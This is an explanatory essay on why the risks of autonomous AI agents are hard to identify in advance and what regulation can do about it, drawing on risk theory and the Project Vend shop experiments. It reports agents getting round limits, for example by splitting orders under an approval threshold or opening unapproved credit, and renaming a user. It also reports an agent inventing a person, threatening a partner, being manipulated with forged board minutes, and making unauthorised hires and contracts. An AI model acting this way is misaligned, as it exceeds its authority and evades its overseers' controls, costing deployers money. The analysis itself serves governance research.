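# Why the risks of autonomous AI agents are hard to identify in advance, and what regulation can do about it

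## What does it mean to identify a risk, and why does so much regulation depend on it?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions with limited human supervision. Businesses now use agents to write software, answer customers and place orders. Much of the law that applies to agents follows a pattern borrowed from product safety, in which whoever makes or uses the system lists in advance what could go wrong, judges how likely and serious each risk is, and reduces it to a tolerable level. Making the list is called risk identification, and every later step depends on it.

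### An agent that buys office supplies

Suppose a company of sixty people uses an agent to keep its office stocked. The office manager types one instruction: "Keep us in paper, coffee and toner, and spend no more than €1,500 a month." This is a realistic task, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names online purchases among the tasks that one popular agent, Manus AI, can automate.

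Such an agent usually pairs a large language model, a program trained to produce text, with a set of tools. Some tools gather information, and others cause side effects, such as a bank transfer (*Sapien*, 2026). A control program, the harness, gives the model the task and the history of tool calls so far. The model outputs either the next call or a statement that the task is complete. If it outputs a call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the history and prompts the model again. In one round the buying agent opens the stock spreadsheet, and a few rounds later it has searched two catalogues, placed an order and emailed a supplier to ask where the toner is.

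Nobody writes that sequence beforehand. Older purchasing software follows a rule that anyone can read, such as reordering paper when the count drops below ten boxes. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), an agent's language model chooses the actions, their order and their number while it runs, over anything from a handful of steps to thousands, and it uses the results of early steps in later ones. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the agent has. Here the manager set the goal of a full supply cupboard, and the agent chose the supplier, the delivery date and whether to answer the supplier's sales representative.

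The agent's environment is everything that its actions can affect or that can affect them: the spreadsheet, the suppliers' websites, the bank account, the people who read its emails, perhaps another company's sales agent, and the boxes blocking the corridor. The definition of an AI system in the European Union's 2024 AI Act is similarly broad, covering outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines the Act at length.

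Permissions are the tools, accounts, data and money that the agent is technically able to use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for nearly the same thing. Permissions are easy to confuse with instructions. The €1,500 is an instruction, but if the company card has a limit of €20,000, the agent's permission is €20,000. The manager gave the agent access to the office mailbox so that it could read delivery notices, but that permission also lets it read everything else in the mailbox and send replies.

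The agent involves two organisations, which the AI Act calls the *provider* and the *deployer*. The provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. Here the provider is a software firm, which may have built on another company's model, and the deployer is the company with the supply cupboard. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a practical way to identify the deployer, as the organisation that runs the agent and holds the logs. Knowledge is split between the two, so whoever writes the list of risks starts with only part of it. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know the limitations and known failures of their models but not how customers will use them, while users know their own use but may not know about weaknesses that arose earlier in the supply chain.

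### Identify, estimate, reduce, monitor

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standard ISO 31000 in dividing risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, with monitoring alongside. Reed and colleagues found a shorter version in the four regimes they studied: the AI Act, data protection law, and the UK's rules for content platforms and for financial services. In all four, an organisation identifies risks, installs safeguards, watches for failure and then improves the safeguards. The basic cycle is to identify, estimate, reduce and monitor risks, then repeat. For the buying agent, someone writes down that it might order the wrong quantity, estimates how often that would happen and what it would cost, requires a human to approve large orders, and checks the invoices each month.

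The standards define identification as the "process of finding, recognising and describing risks". The result is usually a risk register, a table with one row per risk. Ziosi and colleagues say the register should also record the scope and assumptions behind the rows, the methods that produced them, and each change, so that an outsider can trace and audit the work.

What goes in a row? The most durable answer comes from two engineers who worked on nuclear power. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that anyone who asks about a risk is asking three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? One answer to all three is a triplet (s, p, x), made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. The risk of a course of action is then the whole set of such answers:

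R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

In a later talk, *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) added a small "c", for "complete", to the closing bracket to stress that the analyst wants all the possible scenarios, "or at least all the important ones". He also advised starting from a very clear description of the scenario in which everything goes as planned, since the others branch off from it. For the buying agent, that description lacks detail because the manager specified the goal and left the steps open.

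The AI Act's shorter definition treats risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. It leaves out the scenario, though nobody can put a probability on a harm they haven't thought of. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, find this definition insufficient for another reason. They borrow from disaster research and break risk into hazard (the source of possible harm), exposure (who or what it could reach) and vulnerability (how badly they would suffer). The split is useful for agents because their permissions directly affect exposure. A mistaken order may have the same cause whether the agent has a €20,000 card or a €200 one, but the larger card exposes more money. This approach still depends on someone thinking of the hazard.

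### What an omission costs

Suppose that exactly three things can go wrong with the buying agent in a year, with these invented figures:

| Scenario | Probability in a year | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders the wrong quantity | 10% | €2,000 | €200 |
| The agent pays a fraudulent seller | 2% | €10,000 | €200 |
| The agent accepts a discount that commits the company to three years of minimum purchases | 1% | €60,000 | €600 |

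The simplest measure of risk in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* is expected loss, which is probability times damage. The company's register lists wrong quantities and fraudulent sellers, which together have an expected loss of €400 a year. It omits the discount because nobody thought of it. That scenario adds another €600 a year, so the manager sees an estimate of €400 when the real expected loss is €1,000.

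Doing everything else well does not make up for the missing scenario. Better data might change the 10% to 12%, but estimation only assigns figures to scenarios already in the register. If the company then introduces an approval step that halves the probability of both listed scenarios, the estimate falls from €400 to €200, while the real risk falls from €1,000 to €800. The real risk was two and a half times the estimate before the safeguard and is four times the estimate afterwards, so competent work on the listed risks has made the estimate a worse guide. Monitoring also follows the list, so the company checks quantities and payees and discovers the commitment only when the supplier bills for paper that nobody ordered. It can then add the scenario to the register, but the loss has already happened. A safeguard can also reduce an unlisted risk by luck, for example if the person approving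 orders happens to read the small print, but the register would not show that reduction.

The last column of the table multiplies probability by consequence. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, as it does with the two entries of €200. They wanted the full curve of probabilities against damage. But the curve doesn't fix the omission, because a triplet missing from the set is also missing from the curve.

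They would also have questioned the word "real", because they held that risk is relative to the observer. They recalled a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach inside, the man would have said no, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. They argued that what people call absolute risk is always somebody else's perceived risk. On that view, the €1,000 is just a better-informed observer's figure. That is a fair correction to the vocabulary, but the snake could still bite the man, whatever he believed about the risk.

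The worry about missing scenarios is at least as old as the triplets. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of accidents at American nuclear plants, objected that a finite analysis cannot cover an infinite list of scenarios, and they worried about the ones the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and gave two replies.

One argument was that the risks of every alternative are also incompletely listed. Deciding not to build reactors has consequences that nobody has listed either, so an incomplete list is not by itself a reason to prefer one option over another. The same is true of the buying agent, because the clerk who used to order the paper could also do something unforeseen. But the list may be less complete for the agent, because companies have employed purchasing clerks for a very long time and have seen most of what they do wrong.

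The other reply was to add a row called "other", containing every scenario not on the list, and to estimate its frequency with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that nothing in the "other" row has happened yet, or it would have its own row. This evidence is stronger the longer people have been watching. The method pools the operating years of many similar plants, but an agent released last month has only a month of experience behind it, and after a change of model it is unclear how far even that month counts as experience with a similar system. The calculation also gives only a frequency, and the row needs a consequence too. It is hard to estimate the harm from an event that nobody has described, or to design a safeguard against it, though the row can still justify holding money in reserve.

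### Three ways to miss a risk

Kaplan and Garrick noticed that the scenarios in such tables are categories. "Pipe break" in a reactor study covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each causing slightly different damage. Similarly, a register entry usually names a risk class, which is a broad kind of harm such as overspending or data loss. Each class covers many paths, the particular chains of events that lead to the harm. A list can therefore omit a whole class, or include the class but miss some of its paths.

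An *unlisted class* is a kind of harm that is not on the list. Say the buying agent emails a supplier to hurry the delivery of a special chair. It has read the office mailbox, so it explains that the employee is recovering from a back operation. Every entry in the register concerns money or late deliveries. Disclosure of someone's medical history has no entry, so nobody has estimated its probability, set up a safeguard against it or taken charge of it.

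With an *unlisted path*, the list includes the kind of harm but not the route to it. In the table's discount example, the company had listed overspending but pictured it happening only through a wrong quantity, so it designed its approval step to catch that. An order for a sensible amount of paper at a good price passes the check, even though it comes with a three-year commitment.

A *dismissed risk* is on the list, but someone judged it negligible or left it to someone else. For example, the provider's documents might mention fraudulent sellers and leave the deployer to check for them, while the deployer assumes that any serious product already does, so neither checks. Reed and colleagues describe how this can happen when separate firms in the supply chain keep their knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality, and it never reaches the user. In the table's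 terms, fraud then counts as zero in the estimate but still has a 2% probability of happening.

Whether a risk counts as an unlisted class or an unlisted path depends on how coarse the list is. A register whose only entry reads "a purchase harms someone" has no unlisted classes, but it is useless. Anyone who claims that an incident was "on the list" should therefore check how much the entry specified. The difference between a dismissed risk and an unlisted one also matters after an accident. A dismissed risk has a row in the register, often with a date and a name, while an unlisted class or path has none, so people are left to argue about whether anyone could have thought of it.

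### Why regulators want the list anyway

Lawyers call rules that apply before a system's release *ex ante* and those that apply afterwards *ex post*. A duty to list risks before release has advantages even if the list is imperfect.

A regulator can ask for an organisation's risk register before anyone has suffered harm, compare the listed risks with the safeguards in place, and object if the register is empty. The register can also be used to assign duties, because each risk can have an owner and a deadline. Reed and colleagues observe that regulation allocates responsibility on the assumption that the organisation can predict the risks of its activity and so control them. The AI Act's risk management duty for providers of high-risk systems takes this approach.

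Most importantly, a list of risks made in advance can prevent harms that a court could only compensate for. *Regulating the Risks of AI* sets out the case for acting early, as made by its author, Kaminski, and other scholars. Lawsuits over AI are especially difficult because the systems are opaque, which makes causes hard to prove, because programmers often cannot foresee the harm, and because expert evidence is expensive. Some harms are also slow to appear or hard to observe. If the buying agent overcharges each of five hundred deployers by €40, probably none of them will sue, but a design requirement on the provider corrects the fault for all of them. On this argument, ex ante rules avoid disputes about causation and about what the defendant could have foreseen.

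But they avoid the need for foresight only in court. A duty to list risks requires the same foresight earlier, from people who have seen less. Kaminski writes that AI systems will predictably fail, but not necessarily in predictable ways, which makes it hard to set standards in advance. She also warns that risk regulation works best for harms that are easy to quantify, typically assumes that the technology will be used, and usually does little for people already injured. The difficulty with quantifying harms also affects the register. An analyst working in euros is more likely to leave out an employee's embarrassment over a disclosed operation, or accept it without scrutiny, because unlike surplus toner it has no price.

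The bargain may still be a good one for much conventional software. Gardhouse and colleagues think the AI Act's approach arguably suits traditional AI and even systems that generate text and images. But they argue that agents are a problem for two of the Act's tacit assumptions: that one can draw a meaningful boundary around a system when it goes into use, and that its risks stay fairly stable from then on. Neither assumption fits well with a buying agent that has a mailbox any supplier can write to on any day.

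## Why does acting in an environment make the list of risks so hard to complete?

An agent places orders, sends emails and changes records itself, whereas a program that only returns text can do harm only if a person or other software acts on that text. Six features of acting directly make it hard to complete a list of an agent's risks. The number of things an agent could do is among the weaker arguments, though it sounds the most damning.

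### Ten trillion sequences

Suppose the buying agent has 20 possible actions, such as opening the stock spreadsheet, searching a catalogue or placing an order, and a task takes ten steps. If any action can follow any other, the number of possible sequences is 20 multiplied by itself ten times over:

20¹⁰ ≈ 1.02 × 10¹³

At one test a second, trying them all would take some 324,000 years. Faster computers running a million tests a second would cut the time to about four months, but even at that speed, tasks of fifteen steps would take about a million years. The count also treats "place an order" as a single action, whatever the product, quantity and supplier.

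Running each test once would not be enough either. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva point out that current agents are non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs. An agent that ordered sensibly on Monday may do something else on Tuesday with an identical spreadsheet. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, a review of fifty papers on agent security and related engineering, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that no inspection of the code and no finite set of tests can rule out unsafe behaviour when tasks are open-ended and inputs are new.

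But a company can have a good list of risks without testing every sequence. Most of the ten trillion sequences differ in ways that don't matter. For example, the same boxes arrive whether the agent checks the coffee or the paper first. Suppose 16 of the 20 actions only read information, while the other four change something by ordering, paying, sending an email or editing the spreadsheet. If all that matters is which of those four happened at least once, the ten trillion sequences fall into 2⁴ = 16 groups, and one person could consider every group in a morning. Risk registers already group sequences this way, since each row covers many of them.

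Grouping sequences of actions by whether they place an order can hide a risk, because it puts a plain order for paper together with one that carries a three-year commitment. To separate the two, the analyst must already know that contract terms matter. There are too many sequences to test them all, but the risks can still be identified if someone can tell which differences between sequences are harmful.

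### The agent chooses the means

Reed and colleagues take the term "solution autonomy", meaning the agent's freedom to choose its means, from *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025). Miehling and colleagues say that a system has this kind of agency if it can generate actions towards an objective, represent which actions lead to which outcomes, and adapt to keep performing well when those relationships change. Adaptation is the main reason a risk list is hard to complete. When something blocks the expected route, a conventional program usually stops with an error, while an agent may find another way.

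Miehling and colleagues describe an experiment in a simulated workplace in which an agent needed a particular user, could not find one by that name, and gave the name to a different user. Anyone preparing for that test might have listed a missing user in the risk register and planned an error message, but few people would have listed the possibility that the agent would rename someone else.

The buying agent could treat its budget the same way. Suppose the toner runs out on the 28th of the month, when only €40 of the €1,500 is left. The agent opens a credit account with the supplier so that the payment falls in the following month. This follows the instruction as worded, but leaves the company with a debt that nobody approved. The register listed overspending as a class of risk, but not this path to it. Most of the risks missed because of solution autonomy are of this kind.

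Safeguards can make the list harder to complete. Each one blocks a route, and an agent that adapts may then take another that the analyst had no reason to consider while the easier one was open. If a manager must approve any order above €500, the agent might place two orders of €450. The company therefore needs to review its risk register after adding a safeguard. Limiting the outcome works better than limiting one route to it. For example, the bank could decline any card payment that takes the month's total past €1,500. Purchases on the credit account would still get round that limit, because they don't use the card.

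### Harmless steps, harmful together

An agent has permission to read a manager's calendar and send email. When a client asks to meet at three on Tuesday, the agent replies that the manager is unavailable because she will be at the oncology clinic until four. Reading a calendar and declining a meeting are each harmless, so a reviewer who considers the permissions one at a time will approve both and miss the risk of combining them.

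Twenty permissions make 190 pairs, which a patient person could review in a day or two, but they also make 1,140 groups of three and more than a million combinations of all sizes. A reviewer also can't tell from the permissions alone whether a combination is harmful. That depends on the content of one calendar entry and on who reads the reply, so the same two permissions are harmless if the appointment is with a piano tuner.

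A single harmless action can also become harmful when an agent repeats it. Chen and colleagues call this "side-effect amplification." Suppose the stock spreadsheet changes only when boxes arrive, and delivery takes a week. An agent that checks the spreadsheet every morning and finds the paper low might order ten boxes, the right amount for one order, on each of five days.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by Kim and colleagues of attacks on agents and defences against them. The survey documents agents doing harm using only legitimately granted permissions. Kim and colleagues found that current defences reduce individual kinds of failure but don't prevent this one. This is a problem for deployers because access control, their usual protection, only blocks actions the agent isn't permitted to take.

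### Other people and other agents respond

An agent's risks are hard to list before release because people will respond to it in ways they had no reason to behave before it arrived. Suppose a company uses an agent to buy office equipment. Once suppliers learn that software reads their emails, some will start writing for the software. They might describe every offer as ending tonight, if that turns out to work. Employees may discover that mentioning back pain gets them a better chair.

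Attackers make the list even harder to complete, because they look for whatever the safeguards miss. In the company's register, the chance of paying a fraudulent seller was 2% a year. That figure assumes fraudsters turn up at a steady rate. But a fraudster who finds a message that works on this agent can send it to every company that uses the same product, raising the probability for all of them in an afternoon.

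Other agents respond too. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which groups of agents fail:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. A company's buying agent and its stock-keeping agent might each leave the reorder to the other.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate. The definition is broad, and covers any outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the rest. In a toner shortage, the buying agents of many companies might each order six months' supply and so deepen the shortage for everyone.
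- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete. Two suppliers' pricing agents might both settle on a high price. Hammond and colleagues include the German retail petrol market among their case studies of collusion.

Researchers tested miscoordination with a driving simulation. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on the American convention of moving right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of moving left. A separate model described road scenes to both. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). Each specialised copy had learned a workable rule, so testing it only with drivers who followed the same convention could have revealed no problem.

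The experiment is small, and the researchers deliberately set up the clash, so the 77.5% can't be used to estimate how often agents get in each other's way in real use. Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which more capable agents might make worse, because in those cases the agents' objectives themselves work against the result people want.

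Some harms arise from interactions between agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that one cannot deduce from the behaviour of its individual components. It adds that good behaviour by the components does not always produce good behaviour overall. In one of its scenarios, trading agents on an electricity grid behave as a herd and make prices volatile. By this definition, examining one's own agent more carefully will not reveal such a risk, though simulating many agents together might.

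The flash crash of 2010, mentioned in the essay for SIPRI, is a well-known precedent. Escalating interactions between high-speed trading programs contributed to a 15-minute crash in the American stock market that cost about $1 trillion. Boulanin and his co-authors observed in 2025 that no framework required or enabled AI laboratories to test how their agents would interact with those of other laboratories. Such a framework would help, but a provider can test only against agents that exist at the time, and the buying agent will also meet agents released later.

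### The system changes after the assessment

Even a complete list would go out of date. The provider may replace the model with a new version. A supplier may add a "subscribe and save" button to its website, and an agent with permission to use the site can then sign the company up for recurring deliveries, even though nobody has changed the agent.

Nannini and colleagues call a subtler kind of change *runtime behavioural drift*. An agent may build up memory across sessions, find uses for its tools that the provider did not anticipate, or extend its scope by combining tools. For example, if the manager approves express delivery three times during a busy March, the agent might store this as a preference and still be ordering coffee by express delivery in August, at the company's expense.

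Drift is hard to spot because an agent's behaviour varies anyway. If the buying agent switches supplier this week, that could be ordinary variation that the provider has already assessed, or it could be the start of drift. Nannini and colleagues argue that the provider cannot tell which unless it keeps versioned records of the agent's tools, memory and rules, so that someone can replay an earlier state and compare. They also cite a study by Rath in which the behaviour of groups of language-model agents deteriorated measurably but not at a steady rate. A month without visible change is therefore weak evidence that the next month will be the same. Drift also makes it unclear whether, under EU law, the agent has undergone a "substantial modification" since its assessment.

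Drift shows that listing risks is hard, but not that it is hopeless. Risk management is supposed to be a cycle, and someone can review the risk register on the day a new model or tool arrives. Memory is harder to handle because it changes slightly with every task, so there is no obvious day for a review. That is a good reason to review the register often and to restrict what the agent stores.

### Nobody sees the whole system

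Knowledge about an agent is often split among the provider, the deployer and a third company. According to Nannini and colleagues, most agents in 2025 and 2026 run on general-purpose models from a few suppliers. One company trains the model, another builds the agent around it, and a third deploys the agent.

Suppose the model's provider knows from testing that the model gives too much weight to messages marked "urgent". The agent's provider knows that the agent reads every incoming email in full, and the deployer knows that one supplier marks everything urgent. Anyone who knew all three facts could predict that the agent will over-order from that supplier, but each company knows only one of them, and none looks alarming by itself.

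Commercial secrecy is one cause of this. Reed and colleagues give two others. A company in the supply chain may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may come from the interaction of several companies' technologies and appear only once the system is in use. A law or a contract can address secrecy by making companies disclose what they know, which would at least bring the facts about urgent emails together in one place, but it can't make them disclose risks that nobody knows about yet.

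Affected people are harder to identify when agents pass work to other agents. Nannini and colleagues examine ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard for assessing the impact of AI systems. Its procedure for identifying affected people suits a single agent well. But when a main agent delegates to specialised ones, its assessment may miss the people those agents affect, and the standard has no method for tracing effects through the delegated work. For example, if the buying agent arranges delivery through a courier company's agent, and the van blocks a neighbour's driveway every Thursday, the neighbour may not appear in any assessment.

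### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some researchers go further and claim that it is mathematically impossible to verify that an AI system is safe. Their argument starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. He proved that if some programs have a particular property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

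If "behaves safely" is a property of this kind, no universal safety checker can exist. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no effective verifier can certify safe behaviour over the full range of inputs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) reaches a similar result by showing how to construct a model that would fool any proposed verifier.

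*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies the argument to agents. In its example, an AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper must decide which of them may run. A program must never "open the safe", which stands for any forbidden operation. One program searches for a solution to a puzzle and opens the safe only if it finds one, so it is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program of this type could also establish, for every puzzle without a solution, that the search will never end, which Turing's result rules out.

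Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, provides a real example. A short program could try 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open the safe if it ever found an exception. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program passes every practical test, but nobody knows whether it is safe. If a program is going to open the safe, watching it for long enough will reveal this, but no amount of watching can clear every program that never will.

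The theorem shows that every checker fails on some program, but a particular program may still be checkable. If a program contains no instruction that could open the safe, reading its code is enough to prove that it never will. Pérez-Acle states that the result is about the worst case and gives no probability of harm. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstacle was "adversarial rather than typical", arising mainly with programs designed to cause it.

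A time limit also helps, because anyone can then find out whether a program opens the safe within that limit by running it in isolation for the whole period. This can be slow, and Pérez-Acle also proves that a checker that is always right must spend roughly the full limit on some programs. Every real computer has finite memory, which makes checking all its states possible in principle, but a machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, and 300 bits already give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. It is more practical to let the gatekeeper reject programs it cannot judge. It then needs a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing forbidden, though the list may leave out some harmless programs.

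For the buying agent, that means proving something about a small, simple part of the system. Suppose every payment has to pass through a short program that adds up the month's spending and declines any payment that would take the total past €1,500. An engineer can prove that the total will never exceed this limit, whatever the language model outputs. Proving that the model will always choose a sensible supplier isn't feasible.

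That proof covers only spending, so it doesn't protect against the email about the oncology clinic. Someone has to state a property before anyone can prove it, and identifying risks means stating the properties that matter. Rice's theorem is about checking properties that someone has already stated, so it doesn't explain why lists of risks are incomplete. A company with a perfect checker would still have to decide what to check. The checker's answer would also depend on more than the program, because whether an email does harm depends partly on the person who reads it.

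### How much of this applies to an employee?

Like an AI agent, a clerk who orders paper could act in more ways than anyone could test. The clerk chooses how to do the task, might reveal a medical appointment by combining a calendar with an email, and receives messages from fraudsters. Human sellers fixed prices long before software did. Companies have never had a complete list of what their staff might do, and they have managed by limiting people's authority, checking their work and dismissing some of them. Chen and colleagues recommend treating an agent similarly, as a partially trusted human delegate with limited authority, whose mistakes the organisation is ready to recover from.

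Reed and colleagues consider agents less predictable than employees. They argue that an agent imitates causal reasoning and so may confuse correlation with cause, that it may have a different tolerance for risk from its user's, and that nobody can get a reliable account of why it acted. People are also poor at explaining why they acted. The point about causal reasoning rests on a paper by Miehling and colleagues from early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

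The point about risk tolerance is stronger. No company writes "may tell suppliers about colleagues' operations" in the risk register for its purchasing clerk, because almost any adult would know not to do this. A list of the risks of employing someone can be short because it relies on a lot of shared judgement. A company can't assume that an agent has this judgement, so it can't assume that the risks it left off the list were safe to omit.

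People usually change slowly and one at a time, but a new model version can alter every copy of an agent overnight. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among similar agents as a risk in its own right. If five hundred companies each employ a clerk, the clerks will mostly make different mistakes on different days, but five hundred copies of one agent can make the same mistake within an hour. An agent may also combine parts from several companies that keep secrets from one another, so knowledge of how it works is split among them. It may also have no record the next morning that it ordered ten boxes of paper, which a clerk would probably remember.

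## Does confining an agent to one domain make its risks listable?

An agent's domain is its field of activity, such as running a shop or driving a car. Confining an agent to one domain seems likely to shorten the list of its risks, just as having only one job helps to do for a purchasing clerk, because a narrow domain should mean fewer actions and fewer surprises. But people use "one domain" for three different restrictions.

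Confining the buying agent to one domain could mean giving it a single task, such as ordering office supplies. It could also mean restricting it to one set of operating conditions, such as working only on weekdays and only with three suppliers whose websites someone has checked. Or it could mean giving it one set of permissions, such as a card with a limit of €1,500 a month and no access to the mailbox.

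An agent can have any of these restrictions without the others. The original buying agent had one task, but its permissions went far beyond what the task needed. An agent that can only read files has few permissions, yet a company could use it for dozens of tasks. The restrictions also differ in how firmly they hold. A task is usually an instruction, which the model may interpret loosely. A restriction to certain operating conditions works only if a person or a monitoring system detects when those conditions have ended. The card limit holds more firmly because the bank enforces it whatever the model outputs.

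Small shops and driverless cars are good places to test the restrictions, because both have left a public record of what went wrong.

### A fridge in an office

In 2025 Anthropic let a copy of its AI model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Its partner was Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the result.

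The agent was told to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and not to order far more than the machine and storeroom could hold. It was also told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and chat with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and, without the agent's knowledge, acted as the wholesaler.

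The agent found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for sensitive items, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted them too, and the agent sold the cubes for less than it had paid. It gave discount codes to anyone who argued for one. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it brought them back within days. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

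On 31 March the agent referred to a conversation with a woman at Andon Labs who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another company to restock. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Anthropic does not know what set this off or exactly how the agent recovered.

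### Better tools and a newsroom

Anthropic's follow-up report from December, *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic gave the agent customer records, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. It also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive and a third to design merchandise. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

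The chief executive probably contributed little to the improvement. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same underlying model and so shared many blind spots. Anthropic got better results by making the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before it answered a request, which dealt with a failure that everyone had seen in the first phase.

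Then new failures appeared. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts for onions. When an employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper, which had no authority to hire anyone, tried to hire that employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

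In mid-November Anthropic also let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try both versions in their newsroom. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine there, describes the trial in an article republished by To Vima. The older version, which went first, followed its rules while only a handful of colleagues could message it, but broke them after nearly 70 journalists joined. One journalist persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine. Another invented a company rule requiring it to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. It approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

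The newer version, with its chief executive, resisted for a while. A journalist then produced forged minutes in which a board of directors suspended the chief executive's powers, and everything became free again. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the $1,000 loss to this improved version, but by Stern's account the older version incurred it. Their broader point still holds, because the improved version had done well in Anthropic's offices but gave everything away in another building.

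### What had anyone anticipated?

Anthropic published no risk register for the shop. The agent's instructions are the best evidence of what Anthropic expected to go wrong in the first phase, and the company's report on that phase shows what it knew before the second.

| Failure | What Anthropic had anticipated | How the risk was missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sells cubes below cost and gives goods away (phase one) | Bankruptcy and oversized orders | Unlisted path |
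| The agent tells customers to pay into an invented account (phase one) | Bankruptcy | Unlisted path |
| The agent claims to be a person and threatens a business partner (phase one) | Nothing in the instructions | Unlisted class |
| The agents accept an illegal onion contract (phase two) | Nothing in the first report | Unlisted class |
| Journalists talk the agent into making everything free (newsroom) | The same weakness, already seen in phase one | Dismissed risk |

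The last row sounds harsher than it should. Anthropic knew that people could talk the agent into bad deals, and states that it added no new defences against this for the second phase. Accepting that risk was sensible because the experiment was meant to find weaknesses and only a few thousand dollars were at stake. A company that put the same agent in charge of real purchasing could not justify the risk this way.

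The onion contract is harder to judge. Nobody assessing a fridge in an office would list a breach of the Onion Futures Act as a risk, and a register detailed enough to include it would have to reproduce most of commercial law. But the shorter entry "the agent agrees to a contract that nobody has authorised" would have been enough. It also covers the security guard and a three-year commitment to buy paper. An analyst can arrive at it by asking what the agent is able to do, without knowing which laws a shop might break.

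Permissions limited some of the damage. In the second phase, the agent in Anthropic's offices could not make payments itself, so a human had to be involved before each purchase. The onion contract and the job offer did not go ahead because other employees happened to notice them and object, which is a less dependable safeguard.

### The same task on a shopping street

Andon Labs has since had agents run shops in less sheltered settings. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market in San Francisco, managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent $100,000 and a company credit card. The founders say they don't want to build a chain of such shops, but they expect other companies to, and they want to find out beforehand how much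 autonomy an agent can handle.

Some of the shop's early problems were ordinary retail mistakes, and any shopkeeper's list of risks would include losing money. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes empty windows, no price tags and many candles. Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that a little over $60,000 of the budget was left after about five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs paid to use the model.

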